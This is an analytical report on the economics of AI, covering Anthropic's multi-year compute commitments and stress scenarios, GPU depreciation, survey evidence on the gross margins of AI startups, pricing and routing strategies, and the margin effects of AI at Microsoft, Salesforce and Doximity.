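The comparison favors Anthropic because sales jumped just after it had paid for the training. In the third quarter, its compute costs for training and other uses reached about $7.3 billion, more than in the whole first half, and revenue from later models has to cover them. Adding up all the generations avoids having to match costs to models. From January 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $37.8 billion and an operating loss of about $9.3 billion. Revenue therefore covered all compute costs in that period, including training, but not all of Anthropic's other costs.

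### How contracts turn compute into a fixed cost

Developers reserve computing capacity years ahead and promise to pay a minimum whether they use it or not. Renting chips by the hour would let their compute bills rise and fall with use, but Anthropic pays well above its long-term rates for capacity it rents at short notice, and it may find none in a shortage.

Suppose an AI developer's compute contract costs $10 billion a year and provides enough chips to serve $40 billion of sales. If the developer sells that much, compute costs 25 cents per dollar of revenue, and if it sells half as much, 50 cents. Software companies also have fixed costs, but these are mostly salaries, which they can cut within months, while the compute contract runs for years.

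Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists Anthropic's minimum payments for computing capacity as $121.3 billion to Google until 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon until 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft until 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, since Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

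Anthropic's customers have made few commitments of this kind. Kahn writes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering large customers discounts in return for multi-year deals with minimum spending. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Its payments for the twelve months from October are more than six times that amount.

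According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that buying too little computing capacity would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, around the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are accurate, growth would still fall below the plan about one time in ten.

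### How much Anthropic has promised

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 gave totals from $518 billion to about $900 billion.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September | at least $518bn | deals with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| 26 October | up to $750bn | cloud deals of at least $475bn, plus chip leases |
| 27 October | $630bn | seven contracts for computing services and equipment |
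| 27 October | nearly $800bn | estimates for individual deals, added up |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | all signed purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | the same, updated |

The September total comes from a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) breaks the $518 billion into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX), and more than $20 billion for the chip company AMD.

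The October filing left the overall total blank, as Rijo notes, so reporters added up the deals themselves. Kahn counted up to $750 billion, Tully $630 billion and Lorica nearly $800 billion, depending on which leases and services each included. Some of the increase came from larger commitments, as the Google minimum rose by $10 billion and the Microsoft minimum by $13.5 billion between the September draft and the November filing. Even the later filings may be incomplete, because Sean reports that Anthropic left another Google deal, worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, out of its table of obligations.

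Anthropic can't cancel about $440 billion to $680 billion of the total. The lower figure comes from Tully, who found that 70% of the $630 billion was non-cancellable. The higher figure is based on the 2 November amendment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was conditional, for instance on a supplier financing a data centre, or came with a right to terminate. That leaves $681.6 billion, but some of this may be cancellable too, because Cape Fear Advisors list the SpaceX agreements separately from the $213.8 billion.

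The SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. Anthropic could therefore cut up to $37 billion a year of spending by June 2027. But SpaceX could also withdraw the chips before the long-term capacity meant to replace them is ready.

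The payments start high and then rise. Payments for the twelve months after September 2026 total $69.8 billion in the 2 November amendment and $70.7 billion in the later amendment. Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the earlier figure includes $45.8 billion for longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion for conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if either company gave notice as early as possible.

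Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, that averages $117 billion a year until 2030, three times its annualized third-quarter compute spending. To keep half its revenue after compute, Anthropic would need sales of about $234 billion a year, 3.5 times its annualized third-quarter sales. It has grown faster than that before, but from a much smaller base. OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale. In September, Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, put them at $750 billion.

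### If revenue fell by 30%

A developer with Anthropic's adjusted cost structure from the third quarter of 2026 would spend $58 on compute and $27 on everything else for every $100 of revenue, leaving $15. If customers then cut their spending by 30%, that $100 of revenue would fall to $70.

| | Before | After, if compute falls with revenue | After, if contracts fix compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 | $70 |
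| Compute | $58 | $41 | $58 |
| Other costs | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| Result | +$15 | +$2 | −$15 |
| Left after compute | 42% | 42% | 17% |

The developer remains just profitable if its compute is flexible, but fixed contracts turn the $15 profit into a $15 loss and lower the revenue-to-compute ratio from 1.72 to 1.21. If half the compute were flexible, the loss would be about $6. The developer could use the idle chips for training, which would help its next model but not its current accounts. It could also cut prices to attract more use, but that could start a price war and reduce revenue further.

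Anthropic has enough money to survive a bad year. Sean counts $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion in unused credit. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which brings in about $79 billion before fees from the 956 million shares the company itself is selling.

A lasting fall would be more dangerous, because the contracted payments are due to rise. Suppose Anthropic's revenue dropped 30% below its third-quarter rate, to about $47 billion a year, and stayed there, while other costs held at $18 billion. In the first year, contracted payments of $70.7 billion would leave a gap of about $42 billion. In later years, the gap would be about $88 billion a year if the payments were spread evenly. The company's cash and the proceeds of the share sale, about $211 billion in total, would then last about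 three years. Anthropic could make the money last longer by cancelling its flexible agreements, cutting staff or borrowing. Such a fall would be a sharp reversal, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone.

### How long a chip stays useful

The owner of the chips behind these contracts also has to estimate how fast they lose value. Yearly depreciation on a $30,000 chip is $5,000 over six years and $10,000 over three. The cash is already spent either way, but reported profit differs. Suppose the chip is an H100 that customers rent 80% of the time at $2.74 an hour, bringing in $19,200 a year, and that power, space and staff cost $6,000 a year. The owner's margin after depreciation is 43% with a six-year life and 17% with a three-year life.

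If the chip lasts six years, the company that assumed three has only reported its costs early, and years four to six will look unusually profitable. If the chip is worthless after three years, the company that assumed six must immediately record the $15,000 of its price still on the books as a loss, and its earlier profits were too high.

The argument for assuming a short life is that new chips improve quickly. If a data centre has a limited power supply, it can be worth replacing a chip that still works with a newer one that would earn several times as much from the same electricity. Chips released since 2024 rent for more than three times as much as those released from 2020 to 2023. Newer chips often draw more power, so the gain from replacing an old one is smaller than the gap in rents, but it can still be large.

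One argument for a long chip life is that an owner will keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds its operating costs, which are about $0.86 an hour in the example above. An old chip can also run new models and do less urgent work, such as processing documents overnight, and better software raises its output. Its value therefore doesn't fall as fast as that of the models it was bought to run.

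Rents in 2026 support the longer life. In Sarı's index, the advertised rent for the 2020–2023 group rose by almost a fifth in two years, to $1.60 an hour, although much faster chips had come onto the market. At that price an owner would still want to run these chips, including designs that were six years old. But chips were scarce, and if supply caught up with demand, the owners of older chips would probably lose customers first. Advertised prices also tend to exceed what customers pay, and the mix of chips in the group may have changed.

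The same uncertainty affects the resale price of a used chip, since a buyer pays for the rent it can still earn. A four-year-old H100 with two years of work left will earn about $26,400 after running costs if it keeps renting at $2.74 an hour, but $7,200 if the rent halves. An owner who assumed a six-year life values it at $10,000, which is cautious at 2026 rents but too high if they halve.

Anthropic has so far left most of this risk to the cloud companies that own the chips it uses, although their prices presumably include a charge for it. Anthropic is now taking on more of the risk itself. The Broadcom-related leases bind both sides unless one defaults, so Anthropic will have to keep paying for that equipment even if better chips make it obsolete. Tully reports that Anthropic also plans to buy some chips and install them in data centres that other companies run, and that chips and other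 equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. If Anthropic bought $30 billion of chips, depreciating them over three years instead of six would add $5 billion to its yearly costs, or about 7% of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

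## Surveys and case reports: the margins of companies that build on AI models

Application companies carry less of the risk of training and compute contracts, but they pay for it indirectly because their costs include the model developer's margin. Most are private and publish no accounts, so the evidence on their margins comes mainly from surveys by two investment firms and press reports about a few well-known products.

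### Two surveys of about 300 executives

The investment firm ICONIQ regularly surveys about 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Its *2026 State of AI* (2026), published in January, uses answers from December 2025. Its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) came out in July, and SaaStr (2026), a publication for software founders, dates that survey to the second quarter. The companies in the January edition had annual revenue from under $5 million to over $1 billion. SaaStr reports that 85% of them were based in North America, and Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) reports that most had revenue below $100 million.

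The executives reported the gross margin on their AI products, which may differ from the margin of the whole company. The averages were:

| Year | January edition | July edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | – |
| 2025 | 45% | 45% |
| 2026 (projected) | 52% | 53% |
| 2027 (projected) | – | 59% |

The two editions give the same figure for 2025 and differ by one point on 2026. Different executives answered each time, and the second group already knew how 2026 had begun. The gap could also be chance. If a typical company's margin were 25 points from the average, the average of 300 answers would be uncertain by about 1.4 points, and the gap between two such averages by about 2. For comparisons over time, ICONIQ adjusts the figures where necessary for differences in the kinds of company that answered.

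The editions differ more on application companies. In January, according to Upstarts Media, their average margin was 38% for 2025, with 45% projected for 2026. In July, the projection for application products was 60% for 2027, one point above the overall average. Margins could rise 15 points in a year, but the two projections probably cover different groups. The January group consisted of companies that compete mainly on their application. Companies that combine an application with work on their own models were counted separately and averaged 53%. The July figure seems to cover all companies that sell an application, including those that run their own models.

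The average AI product in 2026 has a gross margin about 20 points below the 70% to 80% that investors expect from software. Even the 59% projected for 2027 would keep the operating margin well below what a good software company can reach.

### How much of revenue goes to inference

Inference makes up 23% of total AI product costs at companies whose product is already growing, according to the text of a SaaStr article. Staff make up another 26%, and infrastructure and cloud services 17%. The article's headline and closing advice instead give the 23% as a share of revenue, and that version has circulated since the January survey.

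The difference between a share of costs and a share of revenue matters because many young companies spend more than they earn. If inference makes up 23% of AI product costs, a company with $10 million of revenue and $15 million of those costs would spend $3.45 million on inference, or 35% of revenue. If its costs were $8 million, it would spend 18% of revenue.

The average gross margin of 45% gives a rough check on inference's share of revenue. Cost of revenue takes the other 55 cents of each dollar. If inference and cloud services made up all of that, in the proportion of 23 to 17, inference would take about 32 cents. Cost of revenue also includes support staff and payment fees, so inference's average share is probably lower, perhaps 20% to 30% of revenue.

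Inference also rises from 20% of costs before launch to 23% at scale, while the share for staff falls from 32% to 26%. This shift does not by itself lower the margin, since revenue may grow faster than costs.

### Fast growers at 25%, steadier companies at 60%

An average of 45% can combine two very different groups. In *The State of AI 2025*, Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied 20 fast-growing AI startups for the venture capital firm Bessemer. They sorted the startups, which included Perplexity, Abridge and Cursor, into "Supernovas" and "Shooting Stars".

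| | Supernovas | Shooting Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue, first year | about $40m | about $3m |
| Annual recurring revenue, second year | about $125m | about $12m |
| Gross margin | about 25% | about 60% |
| Annual recurring revenue per employee | $1.13m | $164,000 |

Ten of the 20 companies were Supernovas. If the other ten were all Shooting Stars, the simple average gross margin would be about 43%, close to the ICONIQ average for 2025, although neither group's margin is near that figure. The 25% may overstate the Supernovas' gross margins, which are often negative according to a footnote in *State of AI*, Bessemer's slides on this research (not the OpenRouter study of the same name).

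Bennett and colleagues attribute the low margins to competition. The products do little more than the underlying model already does, customers can switch easily, and startups give up profit to win the market. Companies with low margins can still earn a high gross profit per employee, which is about $283,000 at a Supernova and $98,000 at a Shooting Star. These figures alone don't show whether a high valuation is justified.

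High-growth companies in the July survey projected better margins for 2027 than everyone else, at 64% against 58%. The apparent contradiction with Bessemer comes from comparing different kinds of companies. ICONIQ's *2025 State of AI Report* (2025) counted a company with $25 million to $250 million of revenue as high-growth if it grew 50% a year, while Bessemer's Supernovas tripled their revenue between the first year and the second. A company can grow 50% a year without selling below cost.

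By February 2026, Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* (2026) put the usual gross margin of AI companies at 50% to 60%, compared with 80% to 90% for subscription software. This range is close to ICONIQ's projection for the year, but it is Bessemer's general impression from its work with startups, and the playbook gives no sample.

### What the surveys cannot show

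Executives choose whether to answer surveys, and in the 2025 ICONIQ survey they could skip questions. A founder with a negative margin has more reason to skip the question about margins than one with a margin of 70%. Startups that have already failed are missing. Bessemer chose its 20 companies for their fast growth, so its figures describe successful startups rather than typical ones.

Both firms also invest in the kind of company they study, so they gain if other investors believe that margins are rising. Some of the executives in the ICONIQ surveys run companies in its portfolio, and Bessemer had put more than $1 billion into AI startups by August 2025. Bessemer did publish the unflattering figures for Supernovas, which makes deliberate selection less likely, but outsiders cannot check the answers against the companies' accounts. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are also forecasts by people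 responsible for meeting them.

A simple average of margins gives every company the same weight, whatever its revenue. Suppose one company earns $10 million at a margin of 80% and another earns $990 million at 30%. The average margin is 55%, but their combined margin on $1 billion of revenue is only 30.5%. If the largest AI sellers have the lowest margins, as Bessemer's figures suggest, the surveys overstate the industry's overall margin.

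Companies also calculate the margins they report in different ways. For instance, some count compute for free users as marketing, while others count it as a cost of revenue. The margin on an AI feature is also hard to measure when the feature is part of an older product. In the 2025 survey, 33% of the established software companies that had added AI included it at no extra charge. If such a feature adds $8 of inference costs to a $100 subscription, its margin is 20% if the company credits it with $10 of the revenue and 60% if the company credits it with $20. In both cases, the margin on the whole subscription falls by eight points.

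These problems affect the size of the reported margins more than the upward trend. If companies answered the same way each time, the rise from 41% to 45% and beyond could be real even if every figure were too high.

### Why a flat monthly fee fails when use is uneven

In the earlier hypothetical of a $100-a-month AI product, a light user costs $5 a month in inference and a heavy user costs $65. If h is the share of subscribers who are heavy users, the average cost is $5 + $60 × h, so the seller's margin depends on h.

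| Share of heavy users | Average cost per user | Margin | Margin if heavy users' cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | $17 | 83% | 70% |
| 60% | $41 | 59% | 20% |
| 100% | $65 | 35% | −30% |

With the same technology and price, the product looks like conventional software at 20% and like the average AI product in the surveys at 60%.

The share of heavy users is likely to rise. Under a flat fee, another request costs the user nothing, so people use the product for more tasks, including some worth less than the computing they use. New features such as agents make each request larger. The people who gain the most from unlimited use are also the most likely to subscribe and to stay.

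Raising the price would increase the share of heavy users. With 60% heavy users, the seller would have to charge $241 a month to get back to an 83% margin. Many light users would leave, since a rival could charge them $30 and still earn 83%. If only the heavy users remained, the margin at $241 would be 73%, and the seller would have to charge $382 to get back to 83%. Insurers have this problem when they charge healthy and sick customers the same price.

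Actual use is much more uneven than in this example. ICONIQ's *AI Economics is a Design Problem* (2026) cites data from Ramp, an expense software company, on business spending on AI. The median business spends $12 per employee a month, the top 10% about $630 and the top 1% about $7,500, so no single monthly price could suit them all.

### Copilot, Cursor and Replit

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is the best-known early case. It cost individual users $10 a month, and SaaStr (2025) repeats press reports that Microsoft lost an average of about $20 per user a month in early 2023, with some heavy users costing as much as $80. That implies an average cost of $30 for every $10 of revenue. Microsoft could afford the loss, but a startup losing money at the same rate would have needed new investment to keep serving its customers. In mid-2025 GitHub replaced unlimited use with an allowance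 of requests and charged extra for further use. Such limits have since become common, as Gupta's count of price pages showed.

Cursor, a coding tool then made by the startup Anysphere, depended on Anthropic, a supplier that also competed with it. In mid-2025 an investment firm estimated that Cursor was paying Anthropic about $650 million a year on revenue of about $500 million, a gross margin of −30%. Its monthly bill from Amazon's cloud service reportedly rose from $6.2 million to $12.6 million after Anthropic introduced a new service tier. In October 2025 Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, and began sending much of its traffic to that model.

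SaaStr's article also cites an analysis in which Cursor's margin rises from 74% to 85% by 2027. Going from −30% to 74% would require costs to fall from $130 to $26 per $100 of revenue. Composer may explain part of this, but an improvement of that size within months would be extraordinary, and the two outside estimates probably count different costs or customers. Cursor's experience is good evidence that depending on a supplier can be expensive, but it only weakly indicates how far Cursor's own model solved the problem.

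Replit, which lets people build and host applications with an AI agent, had a gross margin of −14% at the start of 2025 and a reported 36% by late 2025. In that time it replaced a flat price of 25 cents per coding task with a price that depends on the work involved and can reach $2 or more. If a difficult task costs $1 of inference, Replit would lose 75 cents at the old price and earn a 50% margin at $2.

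Replit also earns money from hosting what its customers build. SaaStr reports that hosting the average customer's site costs about $4 and calculates a margin above 80%, apparently by comparing this with the $25 monthly subscription. But the subscription includes $25 of usage credits, so if a customer spends them all on the agent, much less is left to pay for hosting. Replit's overall margin of 36% is the more useful figure. It is a large recovery, but only half of what a software company would expect.

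### Charging for use

Metered prices deal with uneven use, because a heavy user's bill rises with the cost of serving them. A cap on a flat plan works almost as well. If the $100 plan included at most $30 of inference and users paid for the rest, the margin on the subscription could not fall below 70%, whatever the mix of light and heavy users.

Between the January and July surveys, the share of companies that charge by consumption rose from 35% to 42%, and the share that charge by results rose from 18% to 23%. The share that sell subscriptions hardly changed, at 57%, because many companies combine a subscription with other charges. Of the companies that charge by consumption, 84% pass at least some of the cost of inference on to customers, and 15% absorb all of it.

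Some reports make this shift look faster than it was. SaaStr says usage-based pricing rose from 19% to 35% in the six months before the January survey. But the 19% comes from an April 2025 question about each company's *primary* pricing model, in which 38% chose a separate hybrid category. The later shares add up to more than 100%, so companies could evidently give several answers. A company with a subscription and a usage charge could therefore count as a hybrid in the first survey and as a user of consumption pricing in the second.

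The evidence that metering raises margins is mostly circumstantial. Replit's margin rose 50 points in the year it changed its prices, but cheaper models and more hosting revenue may also have contributed. SaaStr attributes the rising average in the surveys to falling inference costs, routing and growth, not to pricing power.

Metering also discourages customers. Leena AI, which automates employee support, first charged for consumption and found that its customers became wary of using the product. It moved to prices based on results, and its revenue growth accelerated. Finance departments want a price they can budget for. In the January survey, 46% of executives cited demand for usage- or outcome-based prices as a reason for planned price changes, and 40% cited demand for more predictable prices. A single price list can't easily satisfy both demands.

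A seller that only adds a markup to its token bill also has little room to earn more. The investor Tunguz gives the example of a 30% markup, which yields a gross margin of 23% because the seller keeps 30 cents of each $1.30. Customers can compare the seller's price with the model developer's and buy directly from the developer.

Some customers already buy their own tokens by connecting the application to their account with a model developer. Suppose an application company charges $100 for software that costs $10 to host, and the customer's work uses $50 of tokens. If the company buys the tokens and bills them at cost, it has revenue of $150, costs of $60 and a gross margin of 60%. If the customer buys the tokens, the company has revenue of $100, costs of $10 and a gross margin of 90%. Its gross profit is $90 in both cases. Average margins can therefore rise because more customers pay for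 their own tokens.

### Charging for results

Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for a finished piece of work. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each support request that its agent Fin resolves. Sierra charges nothing when its agent fails. The seller can keep any savings it makes on inference, since the price has no connection to tokens, but it also bears the cost of long conversations and failures. Its margin is

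margin = 1 − c ÷ (r × p)

where c is the cost of an attempt, r the share of attempts that succeed and p the price of a success. If an attempt costs 20 cents and the price is $0.99, a success rate of 60% gives a margin of 66%, and one of 30% gives 33%. Making the agent more reliable raises the margin as effectively as making tokens cheaper. Doubling r has the same effect as halving c.

Agents make the cost of each run hard to predict. One company in the July survey budgeted 10 cents per run for an internal workflow, but the cost rose above $1.50 as agents retried and corrected themselves. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per result, that increase would turn an 80% margin into a loss of more than $1 on every sale.

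Many companies therefore combine a fixed fee with a charge for results. Bessemer Venture Partners suggests a platform fee of twice the calculated cost of delivery, plus credits for outcomes. That fee gives a 50% gross margin on the base plan, so the company needs profitable extra usage to get much closer to software margins. Bessemer's later article, *Durable monetization* (2026), presents four founders with four different approaches to pricing and concludes that there is no single winning formula.

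### Sending easy requests to cheaper models

An application company can cut its costs without lowering its prices by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, a practice called routing. Suppose every request costs $1 on a leading model and 5 cents on a small one. If 80% of requests go to the small model, the average cost falls to 24 cents. If the small model fails on a quarter of those requests and the leading model has to redo them, the average rises to 44 cents, still less than half the original cost.

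However, the saving depends on the share of tokens rather than requests routed to the cheaper model, and difficult requests use more tokens. If the hardest fifth of requests accounts for 80% of spending, routing the rest to a model at a twentieth of the price saves only 19%.

Agents pose a further problem for routing because one model cannot use another's cache. Re-reading a 119,000-token history from the cache costs about 6 cents on Anthropic's Opus. GPT-6 Sol charges less for new input, at $2 per million tokens against Opus's $5, but it would have to process the whole history from scratch, at a cost of 24 cents. Routing therefore works better for whole tasks than for single steps within a long task.

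Routing seems to save money for some companies. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that it halved its AI spending while its token use kept growing, by using routing, caching and cheaper open models as the default. This is the company's own account, and it concerns AI that Coinbase uses rather than sells, so it shows a cost saving but not a higher profit margin on a product. In the July survey, two-thirds of companies reported better economics per query, partly because of routing. A seller whose rivals make the same savings may have to pass them on to customers.

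A company may also spend the savings from cheaper models on better ones. SaaStr describes a software company, backed by SaaStr's fund, that had $100 million of annual recurring revenue and expected to add $6 million of inference costs in a year to stay ahead of competitors. Without extra revenue, that would cut its margin by six percentage points. Gorkem Yurtseven, co-founder of the AI company fal.ai, told Bessemer that running the same model may get cheaper, "but everyone wants the best model".

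### Training one's own model

The most ambitious remedy is to stop paying a model developer for most of the work. Few application companies train a large model from scratch. More often, they take an open-weight model such as Qwen or Llama and train it further on examples from their own product. Tunguz describes distilling a leading model's answers to real customer requests into a small model (under 8 billion parameters) that runs on cheap hardware.

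Building its own model can raise a company's gross margin substantially, but it also adds a fixed cost. Suppose an application company spends 40% of its revenue on inference and could cut this to 10% with its own model, which would take $20 million a year in researchers and compute to build and keep up to date. If the company has no other cost of revenue, its gross margin would rise from 60% to 90%, whatever its revenue. With revenue of $100 million, it would save $30 million on inference and be $10 million better off after paying for the model. With revenue of $25 million, it would save only $7.5 million and be $12.5 million worse off. It would break even at revenue of about $67 million. An investor who looks only at gross margin would miss this difference, because the $20 million is recorded as a research expense.

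The surveys are consistent with model work benefiting larger or faster-growing companies. In April 2025, 77% of high-growth companies adapted existing models and 54% developed their own, compared with 61% and 32% of other companies. The January survey also found a higher margin for companies that combined model and product work. But companies that are already doing well can more easily afford researchers, so their model work may be as much a result of their success as a cause of it.

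*The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a Bessemer survey of more than 300 AI companies, published in November 2026. In the survey, 57% of the companies ran most of their work on closed frontier models from the leading developers. The companies expected that share to fall to 36% as they added open-weight and custom models.

Application companies may need the developer's permission to distil a closed model, which is the cheapest route to a model of their own. If a company does so without permission, the developer could cut off its access, as Anthropic did with the labs that distilled Claude, and the company would lose the model it still needs for its hardest requests. It can avoid that risk by distilling an open model instead, but its own model will then learn from weaker answers wherever the open model lags behind the closed one.

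## Filings of established software and cloud companies

The startups in the surveys have sold AI from the beginning, so they have no earlier margin to compare with. Established software companies sold subscriptions for years before they added AI, and the listed ones publish quarterly results, so an investor can see how a company's margin changed after it began selling AI. However, few companies report AI separately, and other parts of their business changed in the same years.

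### Microsoft's cloud business

Microsoft rents out chips through its cloud service, Azure, and sells its own AI products, such as the assistant Copilot. Its cloud figures combine Azure with online software such as Microsoft 365. The revenue and margins in the table come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and the gross profit is calculated from them.

| Quarter to | Cloud revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
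|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $38.9bn | 71% | $27.6bn |
| December 2024 | $40.9bn | 70% | $28.6bn |
| March 2025 | $42.4bn | 69% | $29.3bn |
| June 2025 | $46.7bn | 68% | $31.8bn |
| September 2025 | $49.1bn | 68% | $33.4bn |

Over the year the gross margin fell three percentage points, but gross profit rose by about $5.8 billion, or 21%. Revenue grew by $10.2 billion, so Microsoft kept about 57 cents of each additional dollar as gross profit, compared with 71 cents of the average dollar a year earlier. Because Microsoft rounds its margins, the true figure could be from 52 to 61 cents. Microsoft attributes the lower margin to the expansion of its AI infrastructure and growing use of AI features, and says that efficiency gains partly offset the fall.

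The effect was stronger in the segment that contains Azure. In one quarter, the segment's cost of revenue rose $4.8 billion, or 47%, which Microsoft attributed to AI infrastructure and heavier use of GitHub Copilot. Gross profit rose $3.1 billion, or 19%. These figures imply revenue grew about 30% and gross margin fell from roughly 61% to 56%. But operating expenses grew only $0.4 billion, so operating margin fell about two points, to roughly 40%.

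Microsoft now charges by usage for more of its AI products. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers paying through metered credits grew more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026, and that credit consumption by GitHub's agents more than doubled. Metering should slow the fall in margin as long as the price of a credit exceeds the cost of the compute it covers.

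Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports cloud revenue of $63.9 billion in the same quarter, 30% more than a year earlier. The company's overall operating margin rose from about 49% to almost 50%. But these results include little of the cost of the newest data centres. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports capital spending of $45.2 billion for the quarter, about half of the company's revenue. If all the money went on equipment with a six-year life, depreciation would add $1.9 billion to quarterly costs, or 2% of revenue at the company's present size. Each further quarter of spending will add more.

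### The mix effect

A company's gross margin is an average over everything it sells, so a less profitable product lowers the margin even when that product makes money. Suppose a company with $100 of revenue at an 80% margin adds $20 of AI revenue at 50%. Its gross profit rises from $80 to $90, but its revenue rises to $120, so its margin falls to 75%. The size of the fall follows from a simple formula:

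fall in margin = AI's share of revenue × (margin on other products − margin on AI)

In this case, AI brings in a sixth of revenue at a margin 30 points lower than that of the other products, so the company's overall margin falls five points. Less favorable circumstances could produce much the same overall margin.

| What happens | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $80 | 80% |
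| Customers buy $20 of AI on top of the old product | $120 | $90 | 75% |
| The company includes AI at no extra charge, at a cost of $5 | $100 | $75 | 75% |
| Customers replace $20 of the old product with $20 of AI | $100 | $74 | 74% |

An investor who looked only at the margin would see little difference between these three outcomes, but gross profit rises by $10 in one and falls by $5 or $6 in the others. ICONIQ's 2025 survey found that giving AI away is common.

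If operating expenses stay at $50 when customers buy the extra $20 of AI, operating profit rises from $30 to $40 and the operating margin from 30% to 33%. The company's highest possible operating margin falls from 80% to 75%, but few software companies come close to that limit.

The formula also shows why outsiders, who don't know AI's share of cloud revenue, can't work out Microsoft's margin on AI. Suppose the rest of the cloud business still had a 71% margin in September 2025, when the overall margin was 68%. If AI brought in 10% of cloud revenue, its margin was 41%. If it brought in 20%, its margin was 56%.

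Some of the fall would probably have happened without AI, because Azure has been growing faster than Microsoft's online software and earns a lower margin. Microsoft told investors that in the year to June 2026 Azure's revenue rose 41%, while revenue for the whole cloud business rose 27%. CIO Dive quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explaining that he does not want to rely on renting out capacity because the company's own products have "a different margin stack". Accounting changes can also affect margins. In an earlier quarter the Azure segment's margin fell slightly, but Microsoft calculated that it would have risen slightly without a change in an accounting estimate.

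### Software companies that buy their models

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has kept its capital spending low by leaving data centres to others. According to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge*, its executives told investors in December 2025 that this was "preserving our gross margins", and that they treat AI models as interchangeable and prefer the cheapest. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October 2026, up from 4 billion in an earlier period.

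Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives an operating margin of 22.8% for that quarter, up from 21.3% a year earlier. This is good evidence that AI has not damaged Salesforce's overall profitability, but weaker evidence about the cost of AI. The operating margin would have risen by the same amount if AI had cut the gross margin by two points while Salesforce saved 3.5 points on sales, research and administration. Revenue grew 13% from the $10.3 billion reported a year earlier in Salesforce's *FY26 Q3 Financial Results* (2025), but $470 million of the new total came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown about 8%.

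Use of AI credits at Atlassian, which makes software for tracking teams' work, was growing more than 20% a month in early 2026, while the company's adjusted gross margin held at about 89%, according to The SaaS CFO, a site about software finance. Mike Cannon-Brookes, the chief executive, said the company could absorb the cost for the great majority of its customers. That may not last, because at 20% a month, use grows almost ninefold in a year. If AI costs started at 0.5% of revenue, they would reach about 4.5% a year later, assuming revenue and the cost per request stayed the same. Atlassian can keep its margin if cheaper models offset most of that growth, or if it begins to charge heavy users.

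AI has so far made little difference to the typical software company's gross margin. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, cites a 2026 benchmark by the research firm Benchmarkit in which the median gross margin of software companies stayed above 80% for four years. The finding is more credible because it runs against CloudZero's commercial interest in emphasising AI's effect on margins. But a median can hide large falls at a minority of companies, and it doesn't show how AI will affect the margins of companies that have barely begun to sell it.

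### What regulators have asked for

US rules require listed companies to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect their results or cash. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised clients in June that this requirement could cover the cost of AI tokens, including the cost of open-ended use by a company's own employees.

By then the SEC had raised the matter with Doximity, which runs an online network for US doctors and sells marketing to drug companies. Doximity's managers had said on an earnings call that higher spending on AI infrastructure had affected results and would continue to do so. In a letter of 23 February 2026, the SEC (2026) asked the company to show how it would address such trends in its filings and to "quantify where possible". According to CloudZero, Doximity replied that the spending had not been material in the nine months to December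 2025, but promised to disclose more about how it affected cost of revenue and gross profit. The SEC closed its review on 26 March.

Doximity's answer fits poorly with its results for the last of those three quarters. Its adjusted gross margin had fallen from 93% to 91%, which MarketBeat (2026) attributes to higher AI infrastructure costs. The company may still have been right that the amounts were too small to matter to investors, since two percentage points of that quarter's revenue is about $3.7 million.

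In its next annual report, for the year to March 2026, Doximity said that hosting and software costs rose by $5.6 million and amortization, the yearly charge for software it had bought or built, by $2.5 million, both to support AI. Together these increases equal 1.3% of revenue, slightly more than the 1.1-point fall in gross margin, from 90.2% to 89.1%. Gross profit still rose 12%, so Doximity is a small real example of profit growing while margin falls. Investors now know how much these costs grew, but Doximity's total spending on AI remains unclear.

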